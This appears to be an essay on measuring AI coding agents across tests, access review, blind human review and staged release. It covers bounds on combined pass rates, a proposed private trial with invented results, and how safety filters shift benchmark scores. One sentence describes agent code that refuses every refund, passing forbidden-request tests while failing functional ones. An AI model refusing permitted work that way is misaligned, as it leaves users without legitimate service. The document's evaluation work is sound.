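Multiplying partial scores may not give the share of changes that pass every step. Suppose one study finds that 60% of an agent's changes pass the tests, another that 80% pass an access review, and a third that 90% survive release. The product is 43%, but the share that passes all three steps could be anywhere from 30% to 60%.

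Suppose an evaluator runs every check on 100 changes, even on those that have already failed one. Forty fail the tests, 20 fail the access review and 10 fail at release. The number that pass every check depends on how many of these failures belong to the same changes.

| How the failures fall | Changes with at least one failure | Changes that pass everything |
|---|---|---|
| No change fails twice | 40 + 20 + 10 = 70 | 30 |
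| The steps are independent | About 57 | About 43 |
| Every change that fails a later step also failed the tests | 40 | 60 |

No arrangement can produce more than 70 failing changes or fewer than 40. In general, for pass rates a, b and c,

a + b + c − 2 ≤ share passing all three ≤ the smallest of a, b and c

If the left-hand side is negative, the lower bound is zero. Here it is 0.6 + 0.8 + 0.9 − 2 = 0.3.

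The product, 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.432, is correct if the steps are independent, meaning that passing some of them doesn't change the chance of passing the others. That seems unlikely for software. An agent may fail both the tests and the access review because it misunderstood the refund function, which moves the result towards 60%. But code that refuses every refund passes any test of forbidden requests and fails the functional tests, which moves the result towards 30%.

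Incident-Arena provides a real example because Fu and colleagues applied both of its gates to all 3,000 attempts. One gate accepted 71.0% of the attempts and the other 46.2%. From those two figures alone, the share passing both could be anywhere from 17.1% to 46.2%. Multiplying the two rates gives 32.8%, but the actual share was 38.0%, so the product would have missed about 156 successful attempts. On 13 of the 20 tasks, every attempt that passed the stricter gate also passed the other, so the share passing both was at its upper bound.

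Multiplying pass rates works if each rate counts only the changes that passed the previous step. If 60% of changes pass the tests and 80% of those pass the access review, then 48% pass both. Separate studies rarely report rates this way. They usually test different agents on different tasks, and then even the bounds don't apply, because a single set of changes might not have all three pass rates. An evaluator has to follow the same changes through every step to find the true share.

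### A trial on the company's own work

A company can do this itself. The shop could take 40 recent requests that its staff have completed. For each one, it would restore a private copy of its system to the state before the work began, then give the agent the original request and the permissions it would have in real use. Because the shop never published the code or the solutions, the agent is unlikely to have seen them in training. OpenAI recommends privately written tasks for the same reason.

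The staff's own changes serve as the baseline. Zhu and colleagues also ask benchmark developers to report suitable baselines, and METR's 68% acceptance rate for human patches shows how much a baseline can matter. The shop can make a fairer comparison than METR's by using the first version each developer submitted, before any review.

Reviewers should not know who wrote a change. METR gave its maintainers the patches in waves, with no issue appearing twice in the same wave, and where a project had two maintainers, it divided the patches between them at random. It also deleted debugging files that the agents had left behind, which helps hide the author. A company that wants to know how much tidying an agent's work needs should count those files before deleting them. Nobody should review a change that they remember from the original work. METR's reviewers also recorded how long each review took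 and how long they would have needed to write the change themselves. A company that records both could estimate whether the agent saves its staff time.

Changes that pass review go to a staged release on the test system, with simulated customers and an imitation payment company. The shop should plant faults in some releases and leave others alone, then ask the agent to decide which releases to roll back and to carry out the rollbacks. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends reporting the monitoring plan for a staged release and the conditions for a rollback. The shop should write those conditions down before the trial, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the result. The staff should do the same exercise, since they may not have practised a rollback for years.

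The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Changes that have passed every step so far | Agent | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 40 |
| Functional tests | 33 | 37 |
| Permitted and forbidden requests | 27 | 34 |
| Blind review | 20 | 28 |
| Staged release on the test system | 18 | 26 |

The agent delivered 45% of the changes and the staff 65%. With 40 changes each, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 41 points, so the trial doesn't quite prove that the staff are better. The table still shows where changes drop out. The agent lost six changes at the access tests and seven at review, while the staff lost three and six, so a written list of access rules might be the easiest improvement to try. If the agent caused no irreversible harm in its 40 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 7%, so there is good reason to keep it away from the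 live database for longer.

### Two objections

Companies also hire programmers through coding interviews that don't test these steps, but they don't then let a new employee release payment code alone. Colleagues review the employee's first changes closely, and the company widens the person's permissions as it sees the results. A company buying an agent often has to rely on a published score instead of that experience, and the agent's developer may replace the model a few months later.

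The fact that a benchmark omits a step is no evidence that agents do worse than people at it, and a low score may only mean that the task is hard. Evaluators can find out by testing people too. In DBA-Bench, a set of repair tasks on live databases cited by Fu and colleagues, human administrators repaired 93.4% of the scenarios safely and the best automated system repaired 17.9%. Without the human figure, a reader could reasonably have attributed the system's low score to the difficulty of the tasks.

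The other objection is that a scope statement goes out of date as agents improve. The score it accompanies certainly does, and the newer score can be lower. Claude Fable 5 scored 65.5% on APEX-SWE in June 2026, according to Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026). After the model returned in July, it scored 54.8%. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* attributes the drop mainly to a new safety filter that passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The Batch's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* points out that a score with such filters describes "a moving target", because Anthropic can adjust them at any time, while a score without them describes a model that the public can't use.

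Benchmarks also go out of date, and OpenAI has withdrawn support for two of them. Anthropic still reported SWE-bench Verified for Opus 5 in July, but its September system card for Fable 5.1 lists only the Pro, Multilingual and Multimodal versions of SWE-bench. Readers can use the date at the top of a statement to judge when to look for a newer result.

The list of missing steps stays accurate longer than the score does. Even if Opus 5 had scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark would still leave out maintainer review. The label "absent" means that the benchmark doesn't test a step, not that the agent would fail it. A developer who believes that a new model handles access control well can add a test for it and change the label to "graded". The shop should repeat at least the access tests and the rollback exercise whenever the agent's developer changes the model or its safety filters.
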